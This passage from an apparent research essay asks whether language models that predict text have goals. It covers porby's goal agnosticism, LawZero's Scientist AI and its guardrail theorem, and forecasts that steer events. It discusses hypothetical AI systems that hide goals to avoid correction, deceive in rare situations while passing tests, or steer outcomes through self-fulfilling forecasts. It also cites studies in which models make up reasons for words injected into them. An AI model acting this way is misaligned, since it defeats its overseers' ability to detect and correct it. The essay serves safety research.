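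Dennett holds that if attributing beliefs and desires to a system reliably predicts what it does, then it has them in the only sense there is. On this view, Keshet's question of whether a system's beliefs mean anything "for the system itself" adds nothing. In reply, Keshet rejects the view without refuting it. The harder question for Dennett's approach is which system we are predicting. If a base model is continuing a salesperson's pitch, we can predict the text well by assuming that the salesperson wants to close the deal. That assumption becomes useless when the prompt changes to a sonnet, but we can still make predictions by assuming that the model continues text plausibly. A post-trained assistant behaves more uniformly across prompts, which strengthens the case for attributing aims to it.

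### People who choose by sampling

If a random draw from one's beliefs could never be a choice, many human decisions might not be choices either. Suppose one button pays out on 70% of trials and another on the remaining 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time. But in many experiments, people press each button about as often as it pays, which is called *probability matching*. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) points out that matching wins only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58% of the time.

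*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that people often respond as if they had drawn one or a few samples from a posterior. In one study, participants estimated everyday quantities, such as the length of a poem or the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the medians of the Bayesian posterior, but individual answers were spread across the posterior roughly in proportion to its probabilities instead of clustering around the best estimate.

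In another study, more than 100 people learned two categories from examples and then classified seven new objects. The share of people who put an object in a given category closely matched a Bayesian average over all possible rules. But each person's seven answers followed one or a few rules. In terms of the two-player example, each person seems to have drawn a source and stayed with it, rather than drawing each answer from the average.

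Vul and colleagues then calculate how much accuracy this strategy loses. Suppose one of two options is correct, and the probability of the likelier one could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Guessing is right 50% of the time and a full Bayesian calculation 75%. Following a single sample is right 67% of the time, and following the majority of three samples 70%. If samples take time, stopping at one can earn more points per unit of time. For example, suppose a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, drawing a sample takes one unit of time, and acting takes five. One sample gives an average of 0.33 points in six units, and three samples give 0.40 points in eight, a lower rate. In the paper's calculations, one sample remains the best policy until acting takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

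Perception may work similarly. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, had people locate brief flashes and bursts of noise, which could come from the same place or from different places. An observer has to infer whether the two had a common cause. The researchers tested whether people then averaged over the two possibilities, went with the likelier one, or picked one at random according to its probability. One strategy fit clearly best for 110 observers, and for 82 of them it was the random pick. Another 36 observers were too close to call. The comparison shows only that random picking was the best of these three models.

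Researchers disagree about why people match probabilities. Saldana and colleagues gave 20 people a task with two options and another 20 a task with three. In each task, one option paid 70% of the time. By the last block, 5 people in the two-option task and 12 in the three-option task were choosing the best option nearly every time. Baboons did so in both tasks when errors went unrewarded. Saldana and colleagues think people match because they are looking for a pattern in the sequence, and that they give up when more options make the search harder. Others have proposed that exploration and the influence of recent outcomes cause matching. The button experiments are therefore weaker evidence for sampling than the studies of everyday estimates and categories.

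Sampling theories of the mind also include a step that a base model may lack. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, assume that the brain cannot read its posterior directly but can only sample hypotheses from it, and that it then has to combine these samples into a response. In the formula used by Vul and colleagues, the agent picks

the action A with the highest total U(A, S₁) + … + U(A, Sₖ)

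where each S is a state of the world drawn from the posterior, and U(A, S) is how good action A would be in that state. The sample stands in for a belief about the world, and the agent then selects an action for its expected results.

When only correct answers are rewarded and *k* is 1, this agent gives each answer exactly as often as a system that outputs its samples directly. We could tell them apart by rewarding wrong answers instead. If both sampled "red", the agent would then say "blue", whereas the other system would still say "red". Randomness is compatible with choice in this model because the agent's response depends on what it stands to gain. Thompson sampling, a method for earning reward under uncertainty, uses draws from beliefs in a similar way.

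### Whether models treat outputs as their own

Keshet's claim that transformers cannot attribute actions to themselves is easier to test than the claim about intrinsic meaning, at least as far as behaviour goes. An exact Bayesian predictor learns the same amount from a slot machine's payout whoever pulled the lever. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested whether this holds for Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. They told it that it was visiting casinos with two slot machines each, listed the past results, and asked which machine it would play next. They then fitted a standard learning rule to its choices:

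new value = old value + α × (payout − old value)

with separate learning rates α for payouts above and below the expected value.

In the first task, run 50 times with 96 visits each, the fitted learning rate was 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. If a machine's expected value was 25 cents, a payout of 50 cents would raise it by about 22 cents, while a payout of nothing would lower it by 2.5 cents. When the prompt also gave the result of the machine Claude had not played, bad results counted for more than good ones for that machine. In a third task, some lines of the history read "someone else played" instead of "you played". Claude again learned more from good surprises than from bad ones on its own plays, with rates of 0.35 and 0.08, but a single rate was enough to describe its learning from the other player's results.

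The wording of the prompt therefore changed how Claude used the same kind of information. This could happen without a sense of authorship. People show similar patterns in these tasks, so a good predictor of human gamblers would reproduce them. Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible on such machines, and these showed the same patterns, which suggests that the asymmetry can be a useful strategy. The learning rates are also inferred from a fitted rule. A tendency to repeat the last choice could produce much the same result, because a player who stays with a machine after a loss appears to have ignored the loss.

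Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied attachment to an earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. In a second turn, the model either saw its first answer or saw "xx" in its place. The prompt also described advice from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, although no such adviser existed. Gemma then gave a final answer. The researchers ran 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions and counted how often the answer changed:

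| Condition | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Gemma was much less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible, but the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed its answer, and its average confidence was 0.21 higher than it should have been, despite receiving no new information. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced the first answer with the wrong one in an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the model changed it 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers.

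Gemma was also too easily swayed by criticism. If it is 92% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall by Bayes' rule to 0.92 × 0.4 / (0.92 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.6), or about 88%. Gemma switched answers about half the time in this situation when its first answer was hidden. Overall, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice had about the right effect.

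Kumaran and colleagues attribute the model's attachment to its own answer to a drive for self-consistency. It could also come from predicting dialogue. People usually stand by what they have just said and have less stake in what others said, so a model that predicts human conversation would treat its own answers differently from other people's. Either way, the model's behaviour depends on whose answer it is, which Keshet's account of outputs as computations without self-reference would not lead us to expect. But keeping an answer is much less than commitment in Keshet's sense, which would include being answerable for it.

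Both studies told the model which outputs were its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can recognize their own outputs without being told. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

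A model could disown "bread" as its reply by rereading the conversation and judging that the word was unlikely. To test whether the model also uses what it had computed before the reply, Lindsey added a pattern of activations representing "bread" while the model processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern for an unrelated word, or adding the right pattern after the reply, didn't have this effect. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

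So the models' answers about what they had meant depended partly on their internal state before the word appeared. Lindsey suggests that this state is a stored prediction of the next token, which serves as an intention because the program samples from the assistant's predictions. This resembles Velleman's view that an intention is a belief about what one will do. It also fits the Bayesian account, since a model could recognise its own outputs by checking them against its earlier predictions. The models may therefore be detecting whether a word was likely rather than whether they had endorsed it. They also accepted words they had not produced once Lindsey altered the record, so their claims to have chosen a word are unreliable evidence that they produced it.

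Lindsey used only a few prompt formats and an intervention that models never encounter in training. In a related test, models were asked to notice and name a concept added to their activations, and even Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated that test on large open models and found that the models could often tell something was wrong without being able to identify the concept. None of the base models Lindsey tried scored above zero after false alarms were subtracted, and Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also conclude that post-training largely brings out the ability. The evidence that models can recognise outputs as their own therefore comes from post-trained assistants, while the description of a model as a posterior sampler fits base models best.

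## Whether a system can predict without preferring anything

The argument's last premise is that a system that only reports beliefs pursues nothing. porby defends a version of this premise for existing language models, and LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is designing a new kind of predictor based on it. Both approaches have trouble when a forecast can change the event it predicts.

### Goal agnosticism

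porby's *FAQ* sets two conditions for a goal-agnostic system. If we sample its behaviour at random, the chance of getting a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction must be negligible. For porby, that means closer to the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic hash than to 0.1%. The system must also have no unconditional preferences about the outside world, so that the best description of it as an agent gives it preferences only about which output follows which input.

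An imaginary machine shows why the definition needs both conditions. It has a switch that selects between InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which writes whatever leads to the worst outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preferences, because everything it does depends on the switch. But anyone who sets the switch at random gets DevilBot half the time.

porby compares a language model's prompt to a switch with 10^500 positions, only one of which gives DevilBot. Random prompts would practically never find it. People don't write prompts at random, though, and someone who wants DevilBot will search for it. porby accepts this and says that we should treat the abilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons.

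porby expects varied training data to remove unconditional preferences. Take a network trained on ordinary chess and on antichess, where the aim is to lose all one's pieces. If a preference for losing pieces carried over into ordinary chess, the network would predict ordinary games badly, and gradient descent would weaken the preference in that context. The preference that survives is conditional on the game being antichess. As the data expands to other games, conversations, program outputs and experimental logs, the sources have less and less in common, and a preference that held in every context would raise the loss somewhere.

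This argument depends more on the breadth of the data than on log loss or Bayes' rule. porby says a perfect predictor of one person would not be goal-agnostic, because its outputs would fit that person's preferences in every context. A network trained on all of humanity might likewise keep whatever preferences all people share, which porby thinks would probably be fine.

### Why steering would appear as bias

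A model might still come to prefer something its training seems to reward, such as accurate forecasts later in the text. A language model could act on that preference only by changing the probabilities it gives now.

Suppose the next word in a story is equally likely to be "slept" or "argued". If the character slept, the rest of the page is easy to predict. If the character argued, a long and unpredictable quarrel follows. A model that preferred easy forecasts later could raise the probability of "slept" from 0.5 to 0.9. In training, this would increase its average loss on that word from 0.69 to 1.20. Gradient descent would penalize that increase without ever rewarding the model with easier text later, because training always continues with the real text, which has "argued" half the time whatever the model forecast.

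porby contrasts this with reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode. If the model's own outputs shape the episode, steering towards easy text can pay.

In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby describes an ideal predictor, whose forecasts have no systematic errors anywhere. Such a predictor cannot steer, because any steering would be a systematic error. For example, it would not try to stop its operators from shutting it down, because it could do so only by giving some word the wrong probability.

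Real transformers depart slightly from this picture. When a transformer processes a token, it can read intermediate results from earlier positions, so training can lead it to do work at position 32 that helps only the forecast at position 64 and makes the forecast at 32 slightly worse. porby acknowledges this but sees no sign that it biases the output towards a goal. Computing ahead doesn't give the network a reason to make one continuation happen instead of another.

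### Goals in the character

Like Shanahan and colleagues, porby accepts that a simulated character can have goals when the model has none. A predictor that continues a strong player's chess record will produce winning moves. A machine that searched by brute force for whatever minimised its chance of losing would also win, but it might take drastic actions away from the board. porby argues that two systems can behave identically on one task and very differently on others, depending on why they succeed at the first.

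This distinction does little for someone harmed by a character's actions. porby's example is covertly dangerous instructions, which are as deadly from an ideal predictor as from a system that wants to do harm. porby claims only that the predictor is much less likely to produce them by accident. One reader of the *FAQ* worried that a powerful system without goals might cause vast and irreversible damage that no part of it wanted, because no part of it cared enough to check. porby agrees that this could happen and classes it as accidental misuse.

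A dangerous character can also appear without anyone asking for one, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses. Suppose a researcher prompts a model with the title page of a brilliant scientific paper dated 2040. To continue the text accurately, the model has to infer who would write such a paper in 2040, and the author may be an AI system, possibly one with aims of its own. A better predictor would imitate that system more faithfully. In Bayesian terms, the posterior in that case has concentrated on a source that pursues goals.

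### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Intelligence* is its ability to acquire and use knowledge. *Goal-directedness* is its capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained on log loss has no such preference, but doubling the weight of one class in the loss would give it one. The paper argues that the dangers it describes require all three components, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control.

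By this definition, a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, as the paper states, but the paper doesn't conclude that the model is safe. People have goals, and a model that imitates people may act on goals its prompt never mentions. According to the paper, such a model would likely absorb self-preservation and the pursuit of power along with everything else, which makes porby's relaxed view of shared human preferences less reassuring. Developers also can't anticipate every character a prompt might produce.

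*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model is not goal-directed as a predictor of its corpus, but that text sampled from it often shows agentic behaviour because it imitates people, who are agents. This is close to porby's distinction between model and character. But porby wants to build on language models and choose the characters carefully, while LawZero wants AI to stop imitating people.

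LawZero's proposed system, the Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. After one good move in the two-player example, the Predictor would output 0.757, while a posterior sampler would output "good" about three times in four. Stating a probability is clearly a report, so the Scientist AI tests the fourth premise without depending on the third. A second component writes hypotheses and arguments, but the Predictor estimates their probability.

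### Labelling what people say

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to train this Predictor. The first requirement is that every record in the data carry a label showing its epistemic status. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements count as factual observations. Almost everything else counts as a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the false sentence "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes the true record that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025.

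The truth of the claim then becomes a hidden variable for the Predictor to infer. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1. A careful source would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, so hearing it from that source raises its probability to 0.5. A source that is equally likely to assert the claim whether or not it is true leaves the probability at 0.1, however many times it repeats the claim. An ordinary language model trained on the same repetitions would become more likely to write the claim, because it predicts what people write.

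The labelled data still contains goals, since many records describe what people want and do, but the Predictor has to explain those goals rather than continue text in the voice of the person who has them. The paper sets out what the labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. It also assumes that a Predictor trained mostly on communication acts will learn to answer factual questions correctly in fields where it has seen few direct observations. The paper calls this an empirical premise that developers would need to test.

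### Training without regard to consequences

The second requirement is *consequence-invariant* training. The training process may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also add observed consequences to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records. But they may not keep a version because it had the best effects after release, whether it was the one customers liked best or even the one that made the fewest errors.

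Bengio and colleagues (2026) also state the requirement as a mathematical symmetry. If we take two futures that the prior treats as equally likely and swap them everywhere, leaving the past unchanged, a Predictor with no preference between them should give the same answers with the labels swapped. They prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this property. The training procedure must have it too, so that training never favours a Predictor for leading to one of the two futures.

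Even with such training, a Predictor might become dangerous by chance on its way to the posterior. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. It starts with a harm that the designers have specified and places a guardrail between the Predictor and its users. The guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of the harm too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would still raise those odds above a set limit. The theorem says that at every step of training

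P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible Predictors can be sorted into bands with similar training loss. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction of any band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

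The proof averages over bands. As the paper acknowledges, it is simple algebra once we assume that *C* has a limit, and nobody can compute either number directly. The case for safety therefore depends on the reasons for thinking both numbers are small.

For *C*, the reason is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. For *R*, the reason is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. The paper gives the example of a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of them. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

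The paper presents this as an illustration and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the intuition that *R* is tiny does depend on something like it. If a network had learned one false generalisation, for example that gradual manipulation is harmless, it could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The probability of making them all would then be the probability of learning that generalisation, which might be closer to 0.01 than to 10^−20,000. The paper notes a related problem in an appendix, which is that dangerous Predictors could be common if harmful errors happened to lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

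*R* is also a property of random networks. To estimate it at the loss of a well-trained Predictor, we would need random networks that happen to do that well, and practically none do. The paper suggests searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

The theorem covers only hidden goals or similar faults in the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of it. It measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, so it offers no protection against hazards for which the data contain no evidence. It also requires the guardrail to work over a long series of answers, each of which might look acceptable on its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as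 a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

porby's argument that steering would appear as bias assumes that there is one correct forecast. This can fail when people act on what they read. Suppose a well-known system announces the risk that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 20% or less, depositors stay calm and the risk is 5%. If it announces more than 20%, they withdraw their money and the risk is 90%. An announcement of 50% would be wrong, because the risk would then be 90%. But announcements of 5% and 90% would both be exactly right. Over many such banks, a system that always announced 5% and one that always announced 90% would both be perfectly calibrated, and one of them would have caused a great many bank failures.

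Scoring the system on what happens afterwards makes things worse. The average log loss is 0.199 when the risk is 5% and 0.325 when it is 90%, so training on outcomes would favour the calm announcement here. But if the alarming announcement caused a panic that raised the risk to 99%, its loss would be only 0.056, and training would favour it instead. Such training rewards whichever forecast makes the world more predictable, which is one reason consequence-invariant training excludes this feedback.

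In an example from the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves one step left or right at a time along a line of whole numbers. The probability that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one a predictor publishes. Suppose the predictor announces 0.75 whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. Starting from 0, the marker reaches 10 after 20 steps on average and then stays near it. If somebody pushes it away, the forecasts bring it back. The predictor reliably steers the marker without ever making a biased forecast.

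The fourth premise is therefore false as a general principle. A system can report only accurate beliefs and still select among accurate reports based on their effects. The premise is safer when the forecast cannot affect the event, because then there is only one correct answer.

The symmetry requirement rules out this predictor. Left and right are interchangeable in the example, so a predictor that announces 0.75 at position 5 must announce 0.25 at position −5, which would push the marker further left, away from 10. But a rule that pushes the marker towards 0 from both sides is symmetric, and the paper concedes that the requirement allows it. The result also depends on a prior that treats all published forecasts as equally likely.

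Text generation is an extreme case of a self-fulfilling forecast, because the program draws each token from the model's forecast. A model's forecasts of its own rollouts are therefore always calibrated, so we can't use their calibration to judge whether the model is steering. The only constraint on a base model's forecasts is its training on text that people had already written.

porby admits this gap. According to *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a predictor that is its own source of truth can choose how to predict itself without expecting a higher loss. If it happens to generalise to such cases in a goal-seeking way, all of them are dangerous. The *FAQ* answers that a prompt nearly always contains enough information to narrow down the forecast, and that different prompts would narrow it in different ways. A model would need a consistent lean towards harmful self-fulfilling forecasts,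 and predictive training gives it no reason to acquire one. This makes harmful steering seem unlikely, but it is an argument about how networks generalise and not about what accuracy requires.

LawZero tries to remove the system's freedom to choose among answers by changing the question. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, an idea that Hubinger and colleagues also discuss. The bank's risk is then 5%, and no other answer is correct. But some forecasts stop being true once they are public, as when a forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers to other roads. And if the imagined situation contradicts everything the system has learned, the system gives it zero probability, and Bayes' rule no longer determines an answer.

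Bengio and colleagues (2026) instead have the Predictor estimate the risk after each possible announcement. For the bank, it would estimate 5% if 10% were announced, 90% if 50% were announced, and so on. Each estimate has one correct value. A separate program then looks for announcements that would come true and picks one by rules that people can inspect. If the rule is to prefer less predicted harm, the program would announce 5%.

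That program selects an output for its effects, so the system as a whole pursues a goal even if the Predictor does not. LawZero accepts this and considers the arrangement safer because the goal is written in code that people can check. Ignoring the effects would not be safer. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that does so and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the rule would select 90%, and announcing that forecast would cause the bank run.

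There is also the practical obstacle that we can observe only what happened after the announcement the system made, not what would have happened if it had made a different one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately answering such counterfactual questions remains an open problem.

### The same forecasts from different mechanisms

Even when only one forecast is correct, a network with a hidden goal could produce it just to avoid correction. Its training loss would be the same as that of a network without such a goal until the goal changed a forecast.

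porby thinks that gradient descent is very unlikely to produce such a network. Early in training, a network with a stray goal would not be capable enough to hide it, so the goal would damage its forecasts and training would weaken it. To take over later, the goal would have to appear so quickly that training could not push back, and the network would have to go on predicting just as well while doing extra work. The most plausible route that porby can think of is a general-purpose search procedure that the network uses for many predictions and that suddenly switches to a different target. porby strongly doubts every step of this route but offers no proof.

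Steering is harder to rule out in unfamiliar contexts. Log loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so a network could steer outcomes in rare contexts while barely increasing its loss. porby replies that nothing in training encourages a network to pursue one consistent goal across such contexts. Some prompts far from the training data might produce agents, but porby sees no reason for those agents to share a goal.

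porby also proposes an informative comparison. Suppose an agent trained by reinforcement learning behaves well in most situations and deceives people in a few. We record only the good behaviour and train a fresh predictor on it. porby expects that the predictor would usually fail to reproduce the deception, because nothing in its data points to it. If so, matching an agent's visible behaviour doesn't automatically copy its hidden goals. But the same reasoning shows how little visible behaviour can tell us, since the original agent would pass every test that covered only those situations.

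The Scientist AI is meant to make hidden goals harder to keep. Its Predictor assigns probabilities to the individual steps of written explanations, and training penalises steps that don't fit together. Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept that a network might still hold beliefs that never appear in those explanations. In that case, they rely on the argument that a dangerous pattern of errors is rare.

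### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that the ability to complete long tasks tends to go together with wanting things, in a behavioural sense of "wanting". Any plan that takes weeks will meet unforeseen obstacles. A system that still succeeds must keep finding new routes to the same result, and Soares counts this as wanting the result, whether or not its designers trained it to predict and whatever it is like inside.

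porby's answer to the chess question in the *FAQ* applies here too. A predictor can continue the record of a determined and resourceful person, and the resulting character will get around obstacles as that person would. The wanting then belongs to the character and ends when the prompt changes. On this view, someone could have a long task done by a system that has no preferences in its other uses.

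Soares's claim is about whatever steers towards the result, which during a task is the model together with its prompt and tools. porby doesn't deny that this combination steers. They disagree about whether the steering can stay confined to one task as tasks become longer and harder. porby admits that there is pressure against keeping it confined, because a system that strongly optimises for a goal will usually outperform one that doesn't, and small increases in agency help with many kinds of work. porby hopes developers will hold back because strong optimisers so often do something other than what their users meant.

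### Testing for goal pursuit

If pursuing a goal means selecting outputs for their effects, we can test for it by changing the effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The result of this test depends on how the system could find out about the change.

One way to test whether a system has goals is to secretly stop its output from having any effect and see whether the output changes. This test would find no goals in any trained network that gets no feedback. If a language model is writing a sales pitch and we arrange for the customer to receive a blank page, the model still writes the same pitch, because the network computes it from the text alone. A chess program trained to win would also play the same moves if we disconnected the board.

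We could instead say in the prompt that the customer has already signed. The pitch would then probably stop, as it would if a real salesperson were writing. This would show that the text responds to its purpose, but not whether the purpose belongs to the model or only to the character.

A third version of the test repeats the training. If we train a base model twice on the same fixed corpus, the two results will be the same apart from chance, even if the model's outputs would have different effects in the world each time. Those effects never enter the training. A model trained on reward will come out differently if different outputs earn the reward. By this test, log-loss training on a fixed corpus doesn't select for goal pursuit. The test would miss a goal that the network picked up by accident, though, because the accident could happen in both runs.

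Researchers have to look at behaviour across many prompts to find accidental goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores a goal by how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume it optimises that goal than if we guess uniformly. A base model continuing a sales pitch would score highly for the goal of closing the sale, but its average score for that goal across unrelated prompts should be close to zero. If a goal kept a high score whatever the character in the text was doing, that would be evidence that the model itself has a preference.

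porby outlines a similar test in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. The researcher cuts a large number of texts in half, has the model rewrite the second halves, and scores the originals and the rewrites by how well they serve various goals. Suppose 2% of the original endings argue that people should keep AI systems running, and 6% of the model's endings do. The difference would suggest that the model leans towards that result. porby also suggests comparing the forecasts of a base model with those of its post-trained version, to see which goals the further training favours. This assumes that the base model had none to begin with.

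Nobody can check every possible goal in this way, and a difference between originals and rewrites doesn't have to come from a goal. The coin-flip rollouts that Falck and colleagues studied drifted from Bayesian behaviour, although no one thinks the models prefer heads. To attribute such errors to a goal, a researcher would have to show that they favour the same outcome across unrelated prompts, including prompts in which the character would want the opposite.

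## How drawing from beliefs can pursue a goal

The fourth premise also fails when forecasts don't influence the facts they describe. *Thompson sampling*, for example, is a method for earning reward in an unfamiliar environment by drawing every action from a posterior. Microsoft, Google Analytics and LinkedIn have used it.

### Two slot machines

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) describes his problem as finding the better of two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. Thompson suggested that if the first drug has probability P of being better, given the results so far, doctors should give it to a share P of the next patients. A drug that looks worse only because of bad luck still goes to some patients, and their results can correct the mistake.

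A program can follow this rule without calculating P. It draws one hypothesis from the posterior and does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true.

Suppose two slot machines each pay one coin with a fixed but unknown probability, and every probability is equally likely beforehand. Machine A has paid 3 times in 4 plays and machine B once in 4. The posteriors are Beta(4, 2) for A and Beta(2, 4) for B, with means of 0.67 and 0.33. The program draws a payout probability for each machine, say 0.58 for A and 0.41 for B, and plays the machine with the higher draw. It plays B whenever B's draw is higher, which has probability

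P(B better) = ∫ 20x³(1 − x) × (1 − x)⁴(1 + 4x) dx = 13/126

with *x* running from 0 to 1. The first factor is the posterior density of A's payout probability at *x*, and the second is the probability that B's is above *x*. So the program plays A with probability 113/126, or about 0.90. If it plays B and B pays, the probability of playing A next falls to 0.82. If B doesn't pay, it rises to 0.93.

Suppose the casino changes the rules, so the player gets a coin only when a machine shows a loss. The posteriors stay the same, but the program now plays the machine with the lower draw, which is B with probability 0.90. The program pursues a goal, because it selects actions for their effects and selects differently when the effects change. Every play is still a random draw from its beliefs about which machine is better.

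People in the button experiments chose each button about as often as it paid. Thompson sampling instead chooses each machine with the probability that it is the better one. That probability approaches 0 or 1 as evidence builds up, so the program ends up playing the better machine almost every time.

Researchers measure its performance by *regret*, the reward that a player would have earned by always taking the best action, minus the reward the program earned. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved a limit on its expected value. For *K* unrelated machines, *T* plays and rewards between 0 and 1, their result gives

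expected regret ≤ √(K × H × T / 2)

where H is the entropy of the program's belief about which machine is best. With two machines and no plays yet, H is ln 2, so the expected regret over 1,000 plays is at most 26 coins. Playing at random would lose 167 on average. After the eight plays in the example, H has fallen to 0.33 and the limit for the next 1,000 plays is 18 coins. Greater certainty about the best action therefore lowers the possible loss. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that for any prior the regret is at most 14√(KT), and that for some priors every method loses at least √(KT)/20. So no method can improve on that growth rate for every prior.

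### Predicting what an expert would do

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derived Thompson's rule without any step in which the agent maximises reward. Their derivation is a reply to the possible objection that, because Thompson's program compares payouts, the goal enters through the comparison and not through the draw.

Their designer faces an unknown environment but has an expert for each environment it could be, meaning a policy built for that environment. The designer wants a single agent that behaves as much like the right expert as possible without knowing which one that is. Ortega and Braun measure the difference by KL divergence, averaged over the possible environments. For an agent that only observes, the solution is the ordinary posterior predictive, as it is for log loss. For an agent that acts, they prove that the only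 solution is

P(action | history) = Σ P(action | environment, history) × P(environment | history)

where the first factor is the probability that the expert for that environment would take the action. They call this the *Bayesian control rule*. The posterior over environments counts only observations as evidence. The agent's own actions came from the agent and carry no information about the environment, so counting them would be self-delusion.

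In the slot machine example, the expert for an environment where A is better always plays A. The agent assigns probability 113/126 to the right expert playing A and draws its action from that forecast, as in Thompson sampling. We can therefore describe its behaviour as seeking coins or as predicting a well-informed player.

The agent doesn't always come to behave like the right expert. Ortega and Braun's convergence result holds only if the agent can recover from early mistakes, which rules out a maze with a trapdoor. It also requires that environments which look the same in the long run have the same correct policy. Otherwise the agent might never find out which expert to follow.

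### A transformer trained to name the best action

The control rule needs a list of environments and a way to calculate the posterior. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer that needs neither. Their *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT) learns from records of actions and rewards in many tasks. Each record is labeled with the best action in its task, which the researchers know because they built the task. The transformer learns to predict this label under log loss. It never acts or receives a reward during training.

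The best possible forecast is again a posterior predictive:

P(best action | record) = Σ P(best action | task) × P(task | record)

These are the probabilities that Thompson sampling uses. If training on such machines were perfect, a DPT given the record of eight plays would assign A a probability of 0.90, and a program that chose its plays by sampling from the DPT's forecast would be doing Thompson sampling.

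Lee and colleagues tested this on sets of five slot machines with noisy payouts. The program started with an empty record, sampled an action from the DPT's forecast, added the result to the record and repeated this 500 times. The program's total regret matched Thompson sampling's and that of another standard exploration algorithm, although nobody had trained the DPT to explore. When the record is short, the DPT's forecast is spread over several machines, so sampling from it tries them all.

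In another experiment, the payouts of different actions shared a hidden structure. The training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use this structure, but the labels were still the best actions. The DPT learned to use the structure, earning much more than the algorithm that produced its records and nearly as much as an algorithm that was given the structure.

The researchers also tested the DPT in rooms of 10 by 10 squares where only one hidden square gives a reward. The rooms had reward squares it had not seen in training. They gave it records of random wandering that had earned an average of 1.1, and it earned an average of 61.5.

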